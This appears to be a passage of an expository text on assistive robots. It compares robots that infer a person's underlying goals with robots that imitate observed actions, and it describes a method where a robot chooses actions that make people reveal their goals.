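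Separating the overall intent from its subtasks lets a robot drop or reorder subtasks as long as it fulfils the request. But the overall intent is whatever the person asked for, which may itself be a means to something else. If someone asks for a cloth to wipe up a spill and the spill has already dried, a robot working from the label "fetch the cloth" will bring it anyway.

*Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) describes a trade-off for robots that help without being asked. Robots that infer goals typically need a full list of possible goals and past actions labelled with the right ones. Robots that only predict and imitate a person's next actions don't need these, but they lose the information about what the actions are for. If someone opens the cupboard every morning to get a cup, such a robot can learn to open it first, but it will also do so when the cup is already on the table.

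A robot can also act to find out what a person's goal is. The method in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) chooses actions that lead to situations where people with different goals would do different things next. It relies on hand-written strategies for pursuing each goal and assumes that the goal doesn't change. If its list of possible goals included "wants the cupboard open" as well as "wants a cup", the method could lead the robot to put a cup on the table and see whether the person still goes to the cupboard.
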